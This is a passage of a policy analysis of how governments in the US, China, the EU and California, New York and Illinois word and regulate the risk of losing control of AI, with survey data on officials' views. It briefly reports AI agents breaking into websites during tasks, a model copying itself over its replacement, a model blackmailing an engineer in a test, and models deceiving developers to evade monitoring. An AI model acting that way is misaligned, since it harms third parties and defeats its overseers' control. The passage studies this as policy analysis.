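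Rivalry with China explains the reluctance to slow AI development better than it explains the wording of the statements. Biden's officials also feared losing ground to China, yet they included evasion of human control in a definition with legal force and ordered tests of autonomy. Naming a danger doesn't slow development, and Trump's officials could have kept the tests, which were voluntary and covered as few as two models, while hardly slowing American development.

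The wording best fits the idea that officials see control as an engineering matter, which companies and purchasers should handle like any other defect. On this view, "loss of control" would be too dramatic a term for a product's failure to meet its specification. The Action Plan treats control as a research problem that limits how widely the military can use AI. The June memorandum makes it a property that suppliers must deliver, and the accord makes it something for a company's internal team to monitor and an auditor to check.

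People can hold this view and still care a great deal about the problem, just as engineers prevent most bridge collapses without discussing them in public. But when a product's failure could kill many people who never bought it, governments don't usually leave safety entirely to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer would pay for only a small part of the damage. Governments license nuclear reactors and inspect aircraft for this reason. Trump's decision to leave alignment to self-policing therefore suggests that he expects alignment failures to be limited, or that he trusts AI companies more than most governments trust reactor operators. His administration did see a danger to outsiders from cyber-attacks, and in that case it arranged to examine models itself and was willing to have one suspended.

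## Chinese statements on keeping AI under human control

When Chinese officials discuss loss of control, they usually say that AI must always remain under human control. They have repeated this for at least five years, often without describing what would happen if humans lost control. Like Trump's order that military AI be controllable, the statement is a demand rather than a prediction. Officials have been more explicit about loss of control in technical documents and in instructions to other officials, where they had less reason to please foreigners.

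### The formula

The wording is older than the AI summits. In September 2021, an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI, which said that people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with an AI system and stop the system at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. These are mostly rights that people have when using an ordinary product, and the committee did not mention a system that resists being stopped.

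Xi Jinping presented the formula to an international audience on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Under the initiative, developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and ensure that it always remains under human control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later, so courtesy towards Britain can't explain the phrase. But human control is one clause in a long text, much of which is about access to AI. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports.

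At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said much the same thing to Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he wanted to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control" and said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. He was probably exhorting Trump rather than assessing the research. Taken literally, his remark about capability implies that people already have what they need to control AI, but the United Nations panel had written two months earlier that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking.

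The British institute's wording became firmer as its test results changed, but Xi's wording stayed almost the same between 2023 and 2026, although AI systems had changed enormously. This suggests that his statements follow a settled political line rather than the latest science.

### What "controllable" covers

The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, has two common uses in AI policy, and only one concerns how AI behaves. In the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", it means that a system does what people want. In *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", it means that China can build and maintain a technology without relying on foreign suppliers, who might cut off access. The American memorandum of June 2026 includes both concerns but doesn't use the same word for them.

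The word for "loss of control", *shikong*, is also broad. In everyday Chinese, it can describe a skidding car or an epidemic that is out of hand. In a government-backed framework from 2025, officials used it for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting out of control, which is a form of misuse. Always translating *shikong* as "loss of control" can therefore make Chinese officials seem more worried about rogue AI than they are.

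Chinese officials also want AI to stay under the state's control, which makes it harder to tell whether they worry about misalignment. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" in their services' output. A chatbot that honestly answered a question about a forbidden subject would be doing what its user asked but disobeying the Communist Party. Officials can use model registration and testing before release to enforce censorship, and the same tools would help against a misaligned model, so their existence doesn't show which concern led officials to adopt them.

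### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The clearest Chinese account of active loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

In version 1.0, the committee put the danger last in its list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. Most of this could have come from the research that British officials cited in 2023. Self-awareness is the exception, because a system could evade its overseers without being aware of itself in any deep sense.

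The committee wrote in Chinese that this outcome "cannot be ruled out" (*bu paichu*), almost the same hedge the British Government Office for Science had used. The official English version has "there is a risk" of it, a slightly firmer claim. A translator may have wanted a smoother sentence, but anyone who reads only the English will overestimate how much the committee affirmed.

| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 |
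|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | last of the ethical risks | a guiding principle as well as a listed risk |
| Severity | AI competes with humans for control | the principle refers to threats to human survival and development |
| Hedge | "cannot be ruled out" (Chinese), "there is a risk" (English) | a future possibility in the list of risks, none in the principle |
| Main measures | emergency controls on AI in government, infrastructure and other important sectors | human oversight at key points, emergency shut-off mechanisms, five grades of risk |

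The most important change is that loss of control moved into the guiding principles. A committee can add a remote danger to a long list with almost no effort, but the principles define what later standards are supposed to achieve. The measures also became more specific. An emergency shut-off is useful against many failures, including cyber-attacks, but it is also the first thing someone worried about runaway AI would ask for.

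Neither version is a law, and compliance is voluntary, as it is under the American accord of 2026. The committee described loss of control more fully than the accord did. The grading in version 2.0 depends on where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it, but it doesn't set a level of autonomy or deception at which a developer must stop.

TC260 presented version 1.0 of the framework as a way to implement Xi's international initiative. It published the framework in English as well as Chinese, presumably so that foreigners would read it.

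### Instructions at home

Xi was addressing a domestic audience when he convened the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, to study AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official account, he said that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In the same speech he called for an "independent and controllable" base of chips and software, this time using "controllable" to mean free from dependence on foreign suppliers.

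Early warning and emergency response go beyond what the formula requires. A leader worried only about what chatbots say would already have censors and licensing rules, and would have less need for an emergency system. But an emergency could also involve people using AI to attack a power grid, and it is unclear from the published account which kind of emergency Xi meant.

Two months earlier, the authorities had published a revised national emergency plan that mentions AI safety alongside familiar hazards officials should prepare for, such as epidemics and cyber-attacks. The wording is again general, and because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", an official could satisfy the plan by preparing only for hackers. The British government hadn't gone much further when Jarvis told Parliament that the national risk register already covered AI as a chronic risk.

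Courtesy to foreigners doesn't explain these texts well, but officials also have to please Xi. Once he has used a phrase, ministries and committees have good reason to repeat it, whatever they think of the danger. Ten Chinese documents containing "under human control" may therefore be one piece of evidence about Xi's beliefs and very little evidence about those of the officials who wrote the other nine. Passages that go beyond his wording, such as the description of AI that copies itself and competes for control, are more informative because nobody had to write them.

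Work that officials don't need to advertise would be better evidence of their beliefs than public statements. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of leading models for self-replication, strategic deception and unsupervised AI research, along with more common tests for weapons and hacking. A government interested only in misuse would have had little reason to want the first three. But the laboratory's scientists may have chosen the subjects themselves, so the tests are stronger evidence that the state tolerates and funds this work than that its leaders asked for it.

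### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was unusually clear for two governments that agreed on little, but it is not evidence that either leader believed people might lose control of AI.

A promise to keep a person in charge of a launch concerns each government's own chain of command. A leader might make it because he feared a false alarm, a hacked computer or a rival's automated system firing first, none of which requires an AI system to pursue its own goals. The Chinese Communist Party also has a long-standing rule that it commands the armed forces, and a Party leader would be unlikely to hand that authority to software.

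The promise would also do little to prevent a passive loss of control. AI systems could select which warnings a president sees and which options his advisers present, leaving him a few minutes to approve a decision he can't check. He would still be keeping his promise, even though people had lost much of the control it was meant to protect.

### One dialogue with two names

The two governments began talking about AI more formally in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described "constructive exchanges" on the subject, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that a formal dialogue would follow. The first round took place in September, a few days before Xi went to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary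 Scott Bessent, who led the delegations, were both economic officials. They could bargain over AI together with tariffs and rare earths, so if either side made a concession on AI, it might have been in exchange for something else.

After the leaders' summit, each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both described exchanges on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, and neither mentioned human control in those passages. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

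The incident channel is more closely related to loss of control than the nuclear statement. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company while trying to finish a harmless task, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website. Chinese officials would suspect an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. An American official could call to explain that nobody had told the agents to break in, but that would help only if the Chinese official who answered thought such a thing could happen.

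Still, the two governments could also use the line to discuss criminals who hack with AI, and neither had published a definition of an "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. It was still unclear by 10 November whether the line was working, since Bessent did not say in his prepared speech that day, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

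The most detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it proposed that China and the US first settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that doesn't report. Its examples were models that get out of control or escape, a fairly direct reference to the active form. Such accounts often float ideas that the foreign ministry hasn't adopted, so the proposal indicated what some officials wanted to discuss and was not a Chinese offer.

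### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the wider gathering that "we have to watch it", but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

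Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he narrowed this to "major" military operations, which would leave out many decisions to fire. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account referred to human control of AI in general but not to military limits. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

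If Bessent's account is right, the agreement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other large operations, and it is equally limited as evidence of what policymakers believe. It wouldn't prevent a passive loss of control either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

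The next round of the official dialogue was supposed to be a separate event, which both sides had confirmed for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days beforehand, the photo caption on an article by Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the round as scheduled. By early December neither government seems to have published an account of it, so we can't tell whether the delegations met or what they said about control. Describing the American plan for the talks, Bessent had said he expected the delegations to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri wanted the talks to go further and cover what developers must do before they release a system.

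### Concern, positioning or slowing the leader

Specialists read this record differently. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that worries about catastrophic AI had spread from a fringe to some of China's leading scientists and policy advisers. One of them is Andrew Yao, the country's best-known computer scientist, who co-wrote a 2024 article on extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton. The framework first listed loss of control as a risk, then made preventing it a guiding principle a year later, as Sheehan's argument would have led us to expect.

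Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley were more sceptical in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They thought China's ambition in AI and its poor handling of past technological accidents made a disaster more likely there. They wrote before most of the documents discussed here, but their doubt is still reasonable because official plans also encourage people to hand work to AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who feared a passive loss of control would have had reason to hesitate over that target. Those who set it may have thought they could supervise all those agents, or may have been thinking only about growth.

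Talk of human control also helps China's diplomacy. It lets Xi appear more responsible than an American president who rejects guardrails, at no cost to Chinese companies. It also supports the claim that AI needs global rules, preferably made in bodies where China has many supporters. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, asked in September whether a dialogue with the Americans was enough, said the United Nations should be the main channel. These diplomatic benefits explain the speeches better than they explain the Politburo session.

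Others suspect that China wants to slow down the leading country. China would have a motive, since Bessent said it was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips. But in September, when American AI executives were calling for a slower pace, the Chinese foreign ministry rebuffed them and warned against spreading panic, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). A government that mainly wanted to slow the Americans down could have welcomed these calls. China may have feared that an agreed slowdown would also bind its own companies and keep them in second place. In its statements, China mostly asks the leading country to share technology and lift export controls, which would help China catch up without anyone slowing down.

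The warning about panic is also weak evidence against reading the formula as a sign of alarm. Chinese officials may think the danger is small, or they may take it seriously but not want the public to discuss it. If China agreed to tell the United States within days when a Chinese model escapes its developer's control, that would be harder to explain as positioning. The agreement would expose Chinese companies' failures to a rival, and officials who thought such failures were imaginary would have little reason to negotiate a deadline for reporting them.

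## Laws that name loss of control in the European Union and American states

California requires a developer that loses control of one of its most advanced AI models to tell the state within 15 days if someone has been hurt or killed. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws that deal with loss of control, although the EU law mentions it in a recital and leaves the details to a voluntary code.

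A law is better evidence of belief than a declaration because it is harder to make and to undo. Legislators have to draft it, sit through hearings and face companies that oppose it. Officials can then enforce it, and a successor needs a vote to repeal it, whereas Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule without one on his first day in office. Such laws also seem harder to produce than speeches, since the AI bill that Labour promised British voters in 2024 still hasn't appeared.

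Legislators vote on whole bills, so a vote for a bill that names loss of control may not show that a member worries about it. The member may want the bill's protection for whistleblowers and have no opinion on rogue AI, or may copy a clause from another state because companies prefer uniform rules. A clause may also be easy to support because companies already do what it requires. To judge what legislators believe, we therefore need to know who first wrote the clause, whether anybody tried to remove it, and how much it changes what companies must do.

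### A borrowed sentence in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, begins with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their reasons. In one of them, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, they wrote that "international approaches" had called for attention to the dangers of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

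The last fourteen words come straight from the Bletchley Declaration. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so negotiators must have added these words after most of the law was drafted. This looks more like an effort to keep the two texts consistent than a new judgement about the danger.

The legislators did change the beginning of the sentence. At Bletchley, governments had said in their own name that substantial risks "may arise". In the recital, the legislators hedged by crediting "international approaches" with finding the need for attention. The EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it was citing its own statement as if it were someone else's.

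They went further than Bletchley in one respect, because the same sentence lists the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, which is close to what researchers mean by active loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The list also includes biological weapons, bias and disinformation.

Recitals don't impose obligations, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do, as the unofficial guide *Recitals* explains. The relevant articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the definition of that term doesn't mention control. A company could argue that loss of control isn't a systemic risk, but the recital, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, would make that argument hard to win.

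### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, made the duty specific. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the experts' statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter wrote *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Bengio, one of three chairs, also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

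These experts made loss of control one of four risks that a developer must always assess. The other three are harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The experts defined loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is much broader than the one in Bengio's own 2026 report because the loss doesn't have to be permanent.

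Under the code, a developer takes each risk through the same steps:

1. Identify how the risk could arise from the model.
2. Analyse it and estimate how likely and how severe it is.
3. Decide whether that level of risk is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards and start again.

The second step is unusual because a regulator expects companies to estimate how likely loss of control is for their own models. British officials, summit diplomats and American presidents had all avoided putting odds on it. The third step is easier for the companies because they propose what level of risk is acceptable.

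The developer must report the results to the Commission's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, the developer must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

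Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) published a list of signatories with it. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission by other means that it does so.

Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is the largest financial penalty in any of the texts discussed here.

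The EU has the strongest combination of wording and penalties, but different people produced each. Elected legislators created the fines and attached them to a vague term. Appointed experts later supplied the explicit definition, and the Commission accepted it. That acceptance suggests Commission officials considered the risk credible enough to let their regulator act on it. It is much weaker evidence about the beliefs of the hundreds of members of the European Parliament who voted for the Act a year before the code existed.

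### California's SB 53

California's elected legislators voted on the explicit wording about loss of control themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its text is in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

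The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
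- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third item describes active loss of control more plainly than anything the governments at Bletchley accepted, but it doesn't cover passive loss of control. If a hospital system gradually came to depend on a model that nobody could check, the model wouldn't be evading anyone, and the harm probably wouldn't come from a single incident.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from their internal use of models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

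All developers covered by the law must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two of the four kinds of incident concern control. One is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The other is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception category is the best evidence in the law that somebody involved took misaligned AI seriously, because a legislature concerned only with terrorists and hackers would not have needed it.

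The duties are still modest. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or report as required, or doesn't follow its own framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require it to keep a model under control, or to stop if it can't. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

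The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the law leaves out. It caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. Even then, OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed out that the agents were being tested at the time.

### What changed on the way to the final text

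SB 53's stricter predecessor, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, a staff analysis for members, presented the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large models whatever their use and wasn't grounded in enough evidence. He didn't dismiss the danger, and wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

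He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for a report. They concluded in June 2025 that evidence of loss-of-control concerns "has grown" even since their draft in March. Wiener quoted that passage in a press release and rewrote SB 53 around their recommendations. Two staff analyses, from July and September, trace the wording on control through the last months of negotiation. The July text is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

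| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the law | "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control | "there is concern" that it could have capabilities that pose them |
| Scope of a catastrophe | a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | a single incident |
| Loss of control that companies must report | causes death, injury or damage to property | causes death or bodily injury |
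| Deception of the developer | reportable whenever it happens outside a test designed to provoke it | reportable only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Shutting models down | developers disclose whether they can do it promptly (committee amendment) | nothing |

Legislators thus kept the clause on evading control but weakened most of what surrounded it. The clearest case is the off switch, which was a requirement in 2024, only a matter for disclosure in July 2025, and gone by September. Anyone who expected to lose control of a model would want to know whether its developer could turn it off.

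The change from "growing evidence" to "there is concern" is also striking, since the governor's own experts had just written that the evidence had grown. It replaced a claim about the world with one that would be true if even one person were worried.

These changes don't show that legislators had doubts about loss of control in particular. The softened sentence also covers hacking and biological attacks, and the other cuts were just as broad. According to the September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they removed independent audits and protection for contractors who report dangers, and reduced the maximum penalty by 90%. Another change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

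### Who fought over the control clause

There is little sign that anybody objected to the clause on evading control. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, sent the committee a long letter in September asking for amendments. In the passages that staff reproduced, they objected to the revenue threshold, the handling of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the fines, but not to that clause. They even complained that the bill ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

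Industry may have accepted the clause because it was easy to comply with. Anthropic supported the bill, and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. A company that already tests whether its models evade oversight gives up almost nothing when a law requires it to describe those tests. The clause's survival is therefore weaker evidence of legislators' beliefs than it would be if they had given up something else they wanted in order to keep it.

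Nobody had to defend the clause in public, because nobody attacked it. At the committee's hearing on 11 September, its vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener for the worst scenario he had in mind, and whether it could "destroy the human race". According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he mentioned weapons of mass destruction, attacks on banks and the electricity grid, and large-scale cybercrime. He also mentioned chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, but admitted that these might fall outside the bill. He didn't mention a model escaping its developer's control, although his bill named that risk.

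Wiener had sponsored two bills in two years with wording on loss of control, so he probably didn't think the idea was nonsense. He was trying to win votes, and a blackout is easier to explain than a misaligned model. His answer suggests that he expected misuse to persuade his colleagues more than loss of control would. If he was right, many of them voted for the clause with misuse in mind.

The bill also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. This provision had nothing to do with danger, and it may have won the bill some of its votes. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "the one piece that we should all agree on". The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. Two days later the Senate passed the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

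Members who read their briefing knew what they were voting for. In the September analysis, staff described a model that tried to copy itself over its replacement and another that threatened an engineer with blackmail in an experiment. They also called loss of control one of the "less-established" and "more speculative" risks, and wrote that experts disagreed considerably about it. They quoted the International AI Safety Report's argument that waiting for proof could be dangerous. A legislator who relied on this briefing voted to regulate while accepting that the science was uncertain.

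### New York and Illinois

New York's governor and legislature added the state's control clause when they negotiated amendments to the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which legislators had passed in June 2025. The original text covered serious harm from weapons or from AI acting autonomously, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments added separate wording about a model evading its developer's or user's control, along with the rest of California's definition.

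Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated those amendments before she signed the original bill in December. She wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026. They reduced the penalties and replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

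New York's legislators therefore ended up with a more explicit clause on loss of control in a milder law. The clause probably came in because Hochul wanted her state's rules to match California's, so the change in wording doesn't show that legislators became more worried between June and March. The Senate approved the amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), but a vote for matching rules is also poor evidence of what the senators thought about AI escaping control.

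Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two. The definition also includes a model evading control. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the same two reportable incidents that concern control: a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer. A party summary from Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), describes the law as modelled on California's and New York's.

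The duties in these laws tell us more about legislators' beliefs than the wording does. Illinois requires independent audits, which California had dropped, and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois legislators were therefore willing to impose more on companies than California's were. The Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. But the audits cover weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, so we can't tell which danger led legislators to require them.

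Three states with the same clause are thus much weaker evidence than three states that each wrote their own. The clause is mainly evidence about beliefs in California, where Wiener and his allies put it together. The copies mostly show that legislators elsewhere didn't find the idea absurd enough to remove.

### How much a majority implies

To vote for one of the state laws, a legislator needed to believe only that loss of control was credible enough to justify requiring large companies to write down how they would deal with it. The paperwork costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and the harm it addresses starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, so even a legislator who put the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly vote yes.

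Someone who thought loss of control was likely would find these laws alarmingly weak. In California, a developer can release a model it considers dangerous if it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows a framework it wrote itself. If most legislators had expected people to lose control of AI, they would presumably have fought harder for the audits and the off switch.

Legislators may not have been free to pass a stricter law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so a worried legislator might have accepted a weaker one. The law's weakness is therefore better evidence of what could pass than of what any one member feared. The votes suggest that enough legislators found the risk of losing control credible to regulate it, but they don't show that most of them expect it to happen.

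From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send legislators an annual summary of the incidents that companies have reported, and the technology department must advise them on whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. If legislators voted to bring back the audits or the rule on shutting models down after reading about real failures, that would be better evidence of what they believe than the 2025 vote.

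## What surveys, interviews and former officials show about private views

Between April and July 2026, 111 American national security practitioners confidentially answered a survey asking how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33%. None of the declarations, speeches and laws discussed so far contains such a figure.

People who answer in confidence don't have to please a summit host or get colleagues to approve their wording. But a survey can still mislead, depending on who receives it, who pays for it and what its questions mean.

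### A survey that asked for odds

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues carried out this survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and describe it in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and senior staff of the National Security Council.

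Respondents' estimates varied widely. The middle half ranged from 15% to 75%, although 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. Misuse by adversaries still worried them most, with 72% ranking it among their top three threats from AI. For 39%, the top three included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is close to the passive form of loss of control.

Many of them probably didn't have a permanent loss of control in mind. Only about one in four put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten must have thought AI had at least a 10% chance of operating outside human control within ten years, but less than a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2050. They may have been thinking of something like the break-in at Hugging Face, although news of that incident can't explain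 their answers because the survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. IST recruited people through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others and offered each participant $150. More than 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they resemble the government's AI specialists more than its officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who see AI as an important issue. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

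Nonresponse alone can't account for the result. IST sent 350 invitations, and even if everyone who ignored one would have put the probability of AI operating outside human control below 10%, the respondents who put it at 10% or higher would still make up about 28% of those invited. But IST also chose whom to invite, and a think tank with different contacts might have found a much lower median.

### What pollsters asked legislators

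Surveys of legislators and their staff have mostly asked about topics other than AI loss of control. YouGov questioned British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) six months before the Bletchley summit. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) is a study by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports a poll of congressional staff.

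| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Closest question to loss of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraise, May 2023 | 108 British MPs | YouGov, for Appraise | whether they understood AI's implications for citizens and society | barely 23% felt they did |
| Teneo, January 2026 | 102 British MPs | Yonder, for Teneo | which argument against more use of AI would most persuade MPs | 31% chose fraud and abuse, 29% unpredictable harm |
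| Institute for Family Studies, reported February 2026 | aides in the House and Senate | CNCT Capitol Pulse | who should regulate AI | 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April to July 2026 | 111 American practitioners | IST, with support from the Future of Life Institute | how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years | median of 33% |

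Teneo came closest to asking MPs about loss of control. Of the MPs it surveyed, 29% chose the argument that AI is developing much faster than any regulations designed to control it, and may eventually do large-scale or irreversible harm "in ways we cannot predict". Only 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs. British MPs rated the misuse and loss-of-control arguments about equally, whereas Senator Wiener in California had seemed to expect misuse to win more votes.

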